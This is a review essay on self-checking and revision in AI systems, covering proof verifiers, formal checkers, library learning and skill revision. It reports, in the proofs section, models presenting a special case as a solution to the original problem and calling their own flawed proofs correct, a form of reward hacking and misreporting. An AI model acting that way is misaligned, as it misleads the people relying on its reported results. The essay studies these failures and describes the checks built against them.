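The safest case is a scorer that makes no mistakes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of pairs of answers that a scorer puts in the right order, and shows that a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal for best-of-N. Such a scorer gives the highest score to the best candidate, so no other way of choosing could improve on it.

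The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect which answer is chosen. A scorer that gives the best answer 0.501 and the next best 0.500 still picks the right one. But Razin and colleagues prove that, in training, a model can learn extremely slowly from a perfectly accurate scorer if the scores of the model's likely answers are too close together, and that a less accurate scorer with wider gaps can train it faster. The best scorer for choosing answers may therefore not be the best for training.

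The guarantee doesn't extend to a scorer that is almost perfect. In the earlier example, rewarding a flaw found in one answer out of 100 reduced accuracy on random pairs by at most two points, yet it made choosing among 64 answers pointless. Where the errors fall matters as much as how many there are, because best-of-N selects only the top-ranked answer.

Some tasks have a perfect scorer. For example, a short program can check answers to problems stated as logical formulas. Software tests come close, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

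Elsewhere, reranking can still help if the candidates differ and the judge can tell them apart. Landesberg suggests that choosing among four answers becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, a rough guide from one dataset. A developer can measure this correlation by having people rate several answers to each of a few hundred prompts. The answers should come from the system that will be used, because its candidates may be unusually hard to separate. In a pilot where one Llama model wrote all four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with those of the stronger GPT-5.2, but using them to choose answers recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain.

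## Mathematical proofs: when self-checking finds real errors

Proofs provide the strongest evidence that models can improve their own work in substance by criticising it. A program can't mark a proof against an answer key, but a proof has a definite standard that an essay lacks, since every step must follow from what came before.

### The 2025 Olympiad pipeline

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems that need full proofs. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a single model write, check and correct its solutions.

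The model first drafts a solution, under instructions to put rigour ahead of the final answer and to give a partial result if it can't find a full proof. It then reviews and improves the draft. The same model, with a different prompt, then acts as a verifier. It checks every step and writes a bug report, without trying to repair anything. The report separates critical errors, which break the logic, from justification gaps, where a claim may be true but the argument for it is incomplete. One example of a critical error in the verifier's prompt is concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. With 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, that would make 2 greater than 3.

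An optional step reviews the bug report and deletes mistaken complaints. The model then corrects the solution and sends it back to the verifier. The program accepts a solution only if it passes five checks, and rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure repeatedly to get a correct solution.

With each of three models, the pipeline solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. The first Gemini solutions to problems 1 and 2 used hints, such as a suggestion to try induction, but later runs solved both without hints, using more compute. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* rates problem 6 as very hard, requiring creativity and abstraction.

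| Model | Best of 32 drafts, score | Pipeline, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 |
| Grok 4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 |

The scores for the best of 32 drafts come from MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions. Each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and picked the most promising one for human grading. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) explain in *MathArena* that two judges independently grade each anonymised proof and can give partial credit. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Grok 4 produced a completely correct solution in MathArena's contest, so any points they earned were partial credit.

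The comparison is impressive but not entirely fair. Huang and Yang name no outside graders for their IMO proofs, although they published every proof in full. Google DeepMind (2025) had IMO graders assess its own system's proofs for the same Olympiad. MathArena also graded the proof each model picked, while Huang and Yang could keep running the pipeline until a proof passed. They did not give the two methods equal amounts of computation.

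MathArena independently tested the pipeline on a second competition, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. The published code, run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 94.5%, which would have ranked third among 434 human participants, while Gemini alone scored 57.7%. This confirms that the pipeline produces much better proofs than Gemini alone, but again doesn't show how many extra drafts would have achieved the same result.

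### DeepSeekMath-V2: training a model to assess its proofs

The Olympiad pipeline used general-purpose models as they were. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead trained a model to check proofs, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If the answer followed the required format, its reward was:

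reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

This reward gives a verifier full marks for scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if the faults it lists don't exist. Such a verifier could still rank proofs, but a model revising its work from those reports would be trying to fix errors that aren't there.

Shao and colleagues therefore added meta-verification, a second check on whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's reports, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to grade reports the same way. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by this grade, so a correct score supported by invented faults earned little. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate. However, the meta-verifier measured this gain, and its grades were part of the training reward, so 0.96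 is a local score.

#### Rewarding an honest assessment

The model that writes the proofs also had to learn to judge them. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed its reward to:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-assessment

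The verifier supplies the proof score. The accuracy term is 1 if the model gives itself the same score, and falls as the two scores move apart. The highest possible rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for itself | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof fails, the model gets more reward for admitting it than for claiming success, but a correct proof gets at least three times as much reward as an admitted failure. The model therefore gets the most reward by finding and fixing errors before it answers. The essay loop had no comparable penalty when the author and judge were both too generous.

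As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues ran many checks on each new proof and used meta-verification to confirm the reported faults. A proof got a low score if enough confirmed reports agreed on that score, and a score of 1 if no check found a genuine fault. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human labels entirely.

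#### Which results people graded

Shao and colleagues gave the model a limit of between one and eight successive attempts at each of 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. The model assessed each proof and tried again until it gave itself full marks or reached the limit. They ran 32 separate sequences per problem, and the average final score rose substantially as they allowed more attempts. The proof the model scored highest in each set did significantly better than the average.

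The final verifier, rather than people, graded those proofs by a majority of 32 assessments, and the model had trained against a verifier of the same kind. The curve is therefore good evidence that revision made proofs more likely to pass the verifier, but it doesn't independently show that each extra round made them more correct.

Human experts did grade the results of a much larger search. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In every round, it took the 64 highest-scoring proofs, paired each with eight of its assessments, preferably ones that had found faults, and wrote a revision for every pair. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. The experts gave the highest-scoring proofs these results:

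| Competition | Fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for US and Canadian undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on that Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Every proof that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs. This is much better evidence of accurate self-assessment than the curve, because people graded the proofs.

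The experts graded only the final proofs, however, so their grades don't isolate the benefit of revision. The search was also very large. Sixteen rounds of 512 revisions make 8,192 new proofs for one problem, and checking each one 64 times would require more than half a million checks.

### Messages from a formal checker

A model verifier can overlook an error or accept an argument that is persuasive but wrong. A formal checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows fixed rules. The proof must be written in a language the program can read, such as Lean.

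In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) tested whether a checker's messages help models correct their work. The task was to prove that two programs always behave the same way, which matters when a model rewrites code to make it faster. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each attempted 200 proofs.

Informal checking can miss a false claim in an argument that reaches the right conclusion. In one example, two programs calculate a row of pixels. One resets the variables x and y to zero after finishing each pixel, and the other resets them before starting the next. Opus correctly concluded that the programs were equivalent, but it argued informally that x and y always matched between pixels. In one run, x was 0 in the first program and 5 in the second at that point. The formal version of the argument needs a statement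 that covers this case, and the checker rejects Opus's original claim. Opus later supplied a statement that works.

With the checker's help, the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% to 79.7%. The checker's messages identified faults such as a misapplied rule or a false assumption, and the model could revise the whole proof twice. It could also make extra attempts to fix unreadable output and to prove claims that it had left as assumptions.

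#### What extra attempts could explain

The first figure is for one proof, while the second is for the best of up to three, so some gain is likely even if the model learns only that its proof failed. If each model had the same chance of success on every task and every attempt, then given the models' first-attempt success rates, three attempts would produce at least one correct proof 87.5% of the time, averaged over the five models. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, and it could be as low as 56.4% if models always failed on the same tasks. Without a test of fresh attempts, extra tries could therefore account for anywhere from none to all of the 23-point gain.

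Opus is a partial exception. It rose from 54.5% to 97.5%, whereas three independent attempts would reach at most 90.6%. But 58 of its 200 first responses had formatting problems, and the procedure allowed extra corrections for those.

Formatting also affected the other models' results. The assisted procedure produced correct proofs for 303 of the 436 tasks that had failed at first. In 126 of these, the checker could not read the first response. Fixing an unreadable response is useful, but it doesn't necessarily require better reasoning.

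The totals also imply that about 70 tasks with a correct first proof ended without one, a break rate of 12%. This may be because the procedure inserted new sub-proofs before checking them. Keeping every first proof that passed would have raised the final figure to 86.7% without extra computation.

An accepted proof may also leave much of the work to the checker. Models could state assumptions without proving them, and a solver program then tested whether they held. On 146 tasks that both GPT-6.1 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna eventually passed, Sol relied on such assumptions for 7% of the program statements and Luna for 77%. The solver tested loops only up to a set number of repetitions, which limits what it can guarantee.

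For ordinary mathematics, someone also has to translate the proof into formal language. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates proofs into Lean. The system rarely passed a wrong or incomplete proof, but of 56 fully correct proofs in its user studies, it marked 11 as containing an error and four as incomplete. A user who trusted one of those 11 error reports would try to correct a proof that was already right.

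### How often model verifiers accept flawed proofs

Huang and Yang observed that their verifier seldom missed a critical error, but they didn't measure its accuracy. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested 11 model configurations on 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral mathematics. Experts had graded every proof. In the last column of the table, a rejection counts only if the model's reasons also agreed with the experts':

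| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Even the best of these models accepted more than a quarter of the flawed proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62%. The last column matters more for self-critique, because a correct rejection with the wrong explanation doesn't help the author fix the proof. The models would probably do better on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs that were hard for a model verifier to judge.

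Verifiers can also be too strict. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which used short, simple formal proofs, found that DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs, while DeepSeek-Reasoner accepted 28 of the 53 faulty ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small models could catch most errors when given a variety of prompts, but that verifiers given strict prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

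Checking proofs in smaller pieces seems to help. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), ordinary model verifiers missed the planted flaws in research-level proofs. A system that checked each step separately caught all 10 flawed proofs and passed 8 of 11 valid ones. It rejected one of the other three because it applied a definition literally where an expert would have assumed the usual convention. The test covered only 21 proofs, so the true error rates could be quite different.

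#### What five clean passes can achieve

Repeated checking compensates for an unreliable verifier if its mistakes vary from one check to the next. Suppose one in ten candidate proofs is valid, and each check has the accuracy in the table above and is independent of the others:

| Verifier | Accepted proofs that are valid, one check | Accepted proofs that are valid, five checks | Valid proofs that pass all five |
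|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 96% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 50% | 83% |

Proofs that pass the stricter verifier are very likely to be valid, but it rejects more than two thirds of the valid proofs, so the system must produce many candidates. Assuming that the checks are independent is also optimistic. If a tenth of the flawed proofs contained an error that GPT-5.5 never detected, only about 25% of the proofs that passed five checks would be valid, no better than after a single check.

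Real systems can do well despite this risk. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tried to prove new results in 18 research projects and succeeded in five. Its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and mathematicians in the relevant fields agreed with all 17 decisions. With so few acceptances, the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as about 16%, and the mathematicians' agreement doesn't show how many valid proofs the verifier rejected.

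An and colleagues had found that, in earlier versions of the system, a model checking its own proofs often missed subtle flaws, even in a separate conversation. But GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the 214 proofs, so the improvement may have come more from how the verifier worked than from using a different model. The verifier received only the problem and the finished proof, and it checked the problem statement and citations before going through the argument step by step.

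### Why proofs differ from essays

One explanation is that faults are easier to recognise in a proof than in an essay. A single counterexample shows that a step is wrong, while a judge can always ask for more feeling in an essay. A mistaken complaint may also do less harm in a proof. GPT-4 responded to a request for personal detail by inventing a friend, but if a verifier wrongly reports a gap in a proof, the author can add an unnecessary explanation and the proof is still valid.

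But a definite standard doesn't prevent reward hacking. An and colleagues found that models sometimes changed a problem slightly, for example by proving a special case, and presented the result as a solution to the original. Every step of such a proof can be correct, so their verifier compares the problem statement word by word.

The second explanation, training, does seem to help, though it clearly isn't necessary for every gain, since the Olympiad pipeline worked without it. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that training improved a small model's detection of all three types of error studied. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier that substantially outperformed GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs. But their system also required eight clean checks, so the gain may not come from training alone.

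The gains from self-checking may come from extra computation, which is the hardest explanation to rule out. On short mathematics answers, self-critique without special training did worse than majority voting when both used the same amount of computation. An equivalent test for proofs would compare revision with fresh drafts that use the same number of tokens and go through the same checks. Neither the Olympiad pipeline nor DeepSeekMath-V2 had such a comparison. Huang and Yang attribute part of the benefit of revision in their pipeline to extra room for reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and almost always used them all on its first draft, so a second call let it continue unfinished work.

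Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes systems that sometimes ran up almost $1,000 in charges and still gave a wrong answer, so spending more is not enough by itself. A system benefits from more drafts only if it can tell which are better, and from more rounds of revision only if the criticism is usually right. Most plausibly, recognisable faults in proofs make this possible, training makes the criticism more reliable, and heavy computation turns a modest advantage in checking into a finished proof. No one has measured how much of the final gain comes from revising proofs rather than from drafting and checking more of them.

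## Tool libraries that were built but rarely reused

A lemma, a smaller result that a proof relies on, might help with many problems, whereas a revised proof solves only one. In library learning, a language model saves lemmas or pieces of code as it works, and a program offers them to it again on later tasks. Because the library can be reused, a gain from it should outlast a better answer to one question. Papers on two well-known systems of this kind reported higher accuracy and credited the libraries, but later studies found that the systems had hardly ever reused what they saved.

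### Two systems and their reported gains

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system that translates proofs from ordinary language into a form that Isabelle, a formal checker, can verify. Its prover lists lemmas that might help, retrieves similar ones from the library and writes the formal proof. The system saves every new lemma that Isabelle accepts. Its evolver rewrites saved lemmas in more general forms and tries to prove the lemmas that the prover listed. The paper tests the system on miniF2F, a benchmark of school-level competition mathematics with 244 validation and 244 test problems. With GPT-3.5 models, human-written proofs to translate and 100 attempts per problem, the system proved 55.3% of the validation problems and 50.0% of the test problems. The best earlier results were 48.0% and 45.5%. The library grew to 22,532 lemmas.

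*TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) applied the idea to Python functions. For each question, a model writes 15 short programs. Five use functions from the library, five create a new function, and five ignore the library. The system chooses the final answer by majority vote and regularly deletes functions it has seldom used. On 3,201 problems from the MATH dataset, a small open-weight model, CodeLlama 7B, solved about 20% this way, compared with 12% when it wrote programs without a library.

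### How often a saved item came back

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, looked for the saved items in later solutions. They counted a lemma as reused only if it appeared in at least two solutions, because a lemma that appears once has been used but not reused.

LEGO-Prover's published logs cover 495 solutions from the final, successful attempts. The prover received 1,233 lemmas from the library while writing them, but only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. Because a model may alter a lemma slightly when copying it, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also searched for the lemmas' names. They found six that appeared twice and none that appeared three times.

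TroVE's logs were not public, so these counts come from a rerun of the system. Its final libraries held 15 functions, not counting import statements such as "import math", which a model would write anyway. Across 3,201 questions, correct solutions reused only two of these functions, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

*LEGO-Prover* had reported a more favourable figure. Retrieved lemmas helped with 24% of 135 solved validation problems, and about half of those proofs included a retrieved lemma directly. The two findings are compatible because the higher figure counts any use of a lemma, even within a single problem. Of the lemmas that proofs included directly, 71% came from the evolver's work on the prover's requests. If the prover requests a lemma and then uses the evolver's proof of it in the same problem, the system has split one problem into parts without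 carrying anything over to another.

### Lemmas that serve as examples

A saved lemma might also help indirectly. In one of LEGO-Prover's solutions, the model had to multiply 501 fractions of the form (4k + 4)/4k. The library supplied a proved lemma about the product of the numbers 4k. The model couldn't apply it, but wrote and proved a new lemma modeled on it.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, call this soft reuse and measure it by how much of a lemma's text reappears in a solution. Their score amounts to:

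overlap = 1 − (words of the lemma to delete or replace) / (words in the lemma)

Extra words in the solution don't lower the score, since a lemma is usually a small part of a proof. If 14 words of a 20-word lemma appear in the solution in the same order, the overlap is 0.7.

Isabelle proofs share much of their vocabulary, so some overlap is inevitable. For comparison, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also measured overlap for lemmas that the system had written but not shown to the prover. The lemmas it had shown were more likely to overlap heavily with a solution, which is evidence that the prover used them. But they were no more likely than the others to overlap heavily with two solutions. Direct copying followed the same pattern. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 solutions contained a retrieved lemma word for word, but no lemma appeared in two solutions.

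This is good evidence against copying with small changes. It is weaker evidence against indirect reuse, because a model could learn a technique from an example and express it in different words. The counts also leave out any reuse inside the evolver. Running the system without a shared library would test for both kinds of reuse.

### Taking the library away

*LEGO-Prover* reports that, with 50 attempts per problem, the system proved 50.4% of the validation problems with the library and 47.1% without it, a difference of eight problems. But removing the library also removed the evolver, which both maintains the library and retries lemmas that Isabelle has rejected. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2024) suggested that this self-correction, guided by external feedback, explained most of the gain.

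To test this, they kept both parts of the system but gave each problem its own library, so problems couldn't share lemmas. In two runs on 12 problems, this version solved one problem fewer than the original each time. They considered that a strong performance, but one problem in 12 is 8 percentage points, more than the 3.3-point gain they were trying to explain. A library built from only 12 problems also contains little to reuse. The test is too small to show that sharing lemmas doesn't help.

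Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran a better test on TroVE. They kept 15 programs per question but stopped the model from using the library, so it wrote seven programs with a new function and eight without one. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested, significantly in two. In number theory it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. It fell slightly in geometry, where the library had contained only import statements. The researchers concluded that TroVE's gains came from majority voting over varied attempts, and that its library usually made results worse.

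### Matching the cost

If voting explains TroVE's gain, the same model should do about as well by writing 15 ordinary programs and taking a vote. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an equal number of model calls. The plain method's accuracy rose to 24%, twice the figure in the original paper. With one program per question it scored 14%, close to the original figure, so the original baseline probably used only one program too.

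They also found a programming error that had lowered TroVE's accuracy. Its code took a separate vote within each group of five programs and then a vote among the three winners. Suppose two programs in each group give the right answer and the other three agree on a wrong answer, which differs from group to group. The right answer leads by six votes to three overall but loses in every group. Taking one vote over all 15 programs raised TroVE's accuracy from 22% to 25%. This put it one point ahead of the plain method, a difference that was not significant.

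Sesterhenn and colleagues attribute TroVE's original advantage to extra computation, not to voting. The two explanations largely overlap, since the vote turns 15 attempts into one better answer. Both methods could still gain much more from a better way of choosing among the programs, because at least one of the 15 was right on 44% of the problems for TroVE and 43% for the plain method.

For LEGO-Prover, the 2025 follow-up used Draft, Sketch, and Prove as the baseline, a simpler method in which the model translates the informal proof directly, without a library. Each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as a baseline attempt with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. These are the shares of miniF2F test problems that each method proved:

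| Model | Problems, approximately | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 244 | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini | 24 | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| o3-mini | 12 | 19.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% |

LEGO-Prover led in five of the six settings when the number of attempts was equal, but in only one, by 0.7 points, when the cost was equal. Those five settings have at most 49 problems each. On the full test set, LEGO-Prover was ten points behind even with the same number of attempts, so it had no lead that a difference in cost could explain.

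Matching the cost also limited LEGO-Prover to between 3 and 17 attempts per problem, which gave its library little time to grow. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore gave the baseline more attempts instead. With both GPT-4o models, the baseline matched or beat LEGO-Prover at every level of spending. They could not afford to run this comparison with o3-mini.

### Telling a useful library from extra attempts

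A system can contain a reusable component and still get its score from revising or resampling single answers. Three checks help show whether the library contributed: counting reuse, removing the library and matching the cost. None is enough by itself. A high count shows that saved items reach new tasks, but not that they help. *LAGO* (2026), for example, found that its agents took 79% to 86% of their components from a library, but cautions that this measures retrieval, not the value of what was retrieved. Removing the library can show whether it helps, but only if the rest of the system and the number of attempts stay the same. Matching the cost shows whether a simpler method would do as well for the same money, but not why.

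A more recent library does well on these checks. *VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of functions and theorems for proving programs correct in Lean, another formal checker. The researchers built it from separate tasks and froze it before testing, so even one appearance in a test solution is reuse. Three models each had 30 minutes per task on 281 test tasks. They completed 531 of 843 runs without a library and 661 of 843 with one. At least 173 of the 661 solutions cited a saved theorem.

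With the library, GLM 5.2's success rate rose by 16 to 31 points on the three benchmarks while its running cost fell by 14% to 33%, so heavier spending during the test can't explain the gain. The evidence is less clear for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cost 27% to 58% more to run with the library, because nobody tested what the extra money would have achieved without it. The running costs for both models also exclude the roughly $630 spent on building the libraries.

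Rewriting and merging the saved items seems to have mattered a great deal. For example, Zhang and colleagues rewrote a function that sorted numbers by their last digit so that it could sort anything by any chosen property. On one benchmark, GLM 5.2 completed 69% of tasks without a library and 85% with the full one. It completed only 72% when it could search the original solutions instead, and 65% when the library's items were generalised but overlapping ones were not merged.

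Reuse probably also depends on the tasks. More than half of VeriBase's general library concerns lists, which programs use constantly. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the MATH problems are too varied for saved functions to help, and that Python's standard libraries already cover what the problems have in common.

A library can also make an agent perform worse. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write control programs for robots, with and without a library. On the hardest simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.9% of the time with no library, 42.4% with a library it had built itself and 60.6% with one built by another model. Some agents saved unreliable routines or incorrect information and used them in later tasks.

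### Coding agents that rewrite existing functions

Most software projects already contain many useful functions, so an agent can reuse code without programmers building a library first. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether agents call these functions. The benchmark has 75 projects based on five Python code collections. In each project, the agent receives five requests in turn, and its earlier code stays in place for the later ones. A reference solution determines which existing functions the agent should reuse, and a program checks whether the agent's code calls them.

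Even the strongest of eight combinations of model and agent software, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash with OpenCode, missed 24.3% of the functions it should have reused from the original code and 13.6% of those it should have reused from its own earlier code. Some of these misses may be harmless, because an agent can solve a task well without following the reference solution. But the agents also duplicated code. Ma and colleagues counted a function as rewritten if the new code didn't call it but did call at least 80% of the functions it relies on. By the fifth request, 50.8% of projects contained a rewritten function, up from 13.8% after the first.

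The agents' average reuse of their own functions fell from 83.9% at the second request to 69.1% at the fifth, while test pass rates barely changed. Failing to find the functions was not the main problem, because the agents opened nearly all the relevant ones they had written earlier.

An experiment with Qwen3.7-plus shows how far reuse can shift without affecting the tests. Ma and colleagues varied what the agent was told about its earlier work:

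| Information about earlier functions | Own functions reused | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 72.4% |
| Names, inputs and purpose | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 70.2% |

The short descriptions more than doubled reuse, but they came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which the full source code did not. That encouragement may account for part of the difference. The tests check only whether the new code works, so they don't detect the problems duplication causes later, when someone fixes a fault in one copy and leaves it in the other.

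## Improving prompts, skills and agent software instead of single answers

Besides code, an agent can keep written instructions, notes on earlier attempts and changes to the software that runs it. Unlike a revised answer, these affect later tasks. The November 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues lists four lasting targets for improvement: the model's parameters, its harness, the environment an agent practises in, and the improver, which is the mechanism that proposes changes and decides which to keep.

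The source of the criticism doesn't determine whether an agent is correcting an output or changing its harness. A coding agent that uses a test's error messages to repair a program is only correcting an output. If it adds "run the tests before finishing" to its standing instructions, it has changed its harness, even if the model came up with the rule without outside help.

### One failure, two repairs

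Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Write, Execute, Refine*, describe a failure that led to a lasting change. They worked with skills, which are reusable written procedures, sometimes with scripts attached, that an agent can use during a task. In one task, an agent had to create a file and calculate a figure from several numbers. Its skill was vague about both steps, and the agent failed twice.

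Self-refinement would correct the result by creating the missing file and redoing the calculation, but the next agent with a similar task would start from the same vague skill. Peng and colleagues instead had a second model read the record of the attempts and revise the skill. The first revision added an instruction to create a missing file before writing to it, and one of two new attempts succeeded. The other attempt got the calculation wrong, so the next revision added an instruction to collect all the values first and round only the final result. The order matters because three amounts of 0.4 add up to 1.2, which rounds to 1, while rounding each amount first gives 0. With both instructions in the skill, both attempts succeeded.

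Neither rule mentions a particular file or figure, so both could help on other tasks. But the two successes were on the task that inspired the rules, so they are still a local score, and a rule that suits one task can cause failures on another. In *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 learned a form-filling skill from a medical intake form. The skill said to fill in only the fields that the case description mentioned. But a Californian small-claims form required the agent to tick "no" in some boxes when the description didn't mention the topic. The agent completed this form in all four attempts without the skill and in none of five with it, though it still passed 43 of the 47 individual checks. Further practice on the medical form only reinforced the rule. A bad rule in a skill can do more damage than a bad correction to a single answer because it affects every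 attempt that uses the skill.

### Skills tested on new tasks

Peng and colleagues did test their skills on other tasks. They took 200 tool-use tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, revised skills on 50 of them and kept 150 for testing. The reviser was a model with 4 billion parameters that they had trained for the job, using a program's verdict on whether each attempt succeeded. GPT-5.5 merged the revised skills into one for each of four areas, and GPT-4o then used them on the test tasks. The success rates were:

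| Rounds of revision | Files | Trading | Travel | Vehicles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.2% | 78.9% | 62.2% | 64.9% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 60.5% | 86.8% | 67.6% | 67.6% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 86.8% | 70.3% | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 3 | 68.4% | 89.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% | 75.3% |

The gain over two rounds equals about 14 of the 150 tasks, and the drop in the third equals about two. The third round therefore brought no visible benefit, but the evidence that it did harm is very weak. Measuring from the initial skills, which GPT-5.1 wrote, also slightly overstates the method's benefit. GPT-4o did slightly better with no skill at all (68.8%), so having a revised skill added 7.8 points, rather than the 9.3 measured from the initial skills. If Peng and colleagues chose two rounds after seeing these scores, that would overstate the benefit a little more.

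The results depended heavily on which model did the revising. The same small model without the special training produced skills that scored 66.6%, again worse than no skill, while skills produced by GPT-5.5 scored 75.3%. On a set of customer-service tasks, the untrained reviser lowered the success rate from 46.9% to 40.4%, and the trained one raised it to 52.9%. Revising something reusable therefore doesn't guarantee improvement, because when a model misdiagnoses a failure, its mistake becomes an instruction for later tasks.

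The skills worked on tasks that were not used to develop them, but the new tasks came from the same four areas and used the same tools. The results therefore don't show whether the skills would help with a different kind of work.

### Refining the procedure that writes skills

If the instructions for improving skills are themselves a skill, an agent can improve those too. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, had an agent follow such a procedure. It reads the record of failed attempts, proposes one or two revised skills, tests them, sends them to an independent reviewer and decides which version to build on. The agent first applied this procedure to the procedure itself, judging each new version by how much it improved a set of practice skills. It then used the result to write skills for 83 professional tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that pairs each task with a skill written by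 people. With GPT-6 Luna as the model, the pass rates were:

| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| SkillEvolver's | 54.5% |
| Skill∞'s, initial procedure | 55.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Skill∞'s, refined procedure | 60.7% |

The 83 tasks were held out in a different sense from Peng and colleagues' 150. Tao and colleagues used the data released with SkillEvolver, which includes a practice version of every task. The practice versions have different data and file names, and sometimes a different subject, as with the medical and court forms. The agent learned a separate skill for each task from the practice version and then used it on the original. This prevented it from copying answers, but each skill served only the task it was written for, and only the learning procedure carried over from task to task.

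The procedure's practice and test tasks may also overlap. One task used to refine it involved a 3D scene, and one of the 83 test tasks is to export the parts of a 3D scene. Even if these are versions of the same task, one task can add at most 1.2 points to the average, so the overlap could explain only part of the 4.8-point gain. The gain was also uneven. The pass rate rose by 24 points in mathematics, which had only five tasks, and by 22 in media, but fell by 3 to 5 points in cybersecurity, science and industrial tasks.

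The refinement did change how the agent chose between skills. When a revised skill only tied with the old one, the initial procedure adopted it 83% of the time. The refined procedure first checked whether the new attempt had made progress on the fault in question, and adopted the revised skill in 54% of ties. This is a sensible response to noisy scores, though the agent learned it from a handful of cases.

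*FreeEvolve* (2026) reports that a learned improvement skill beat its starting version by 6.9 points on average. In every environment tested, it also beat a control version that a model had rewritten without seeing any results, so the gain did not come just from better wording. A version learned on two benchmarks together and then frozen improved every reported measure when installed in new environments.

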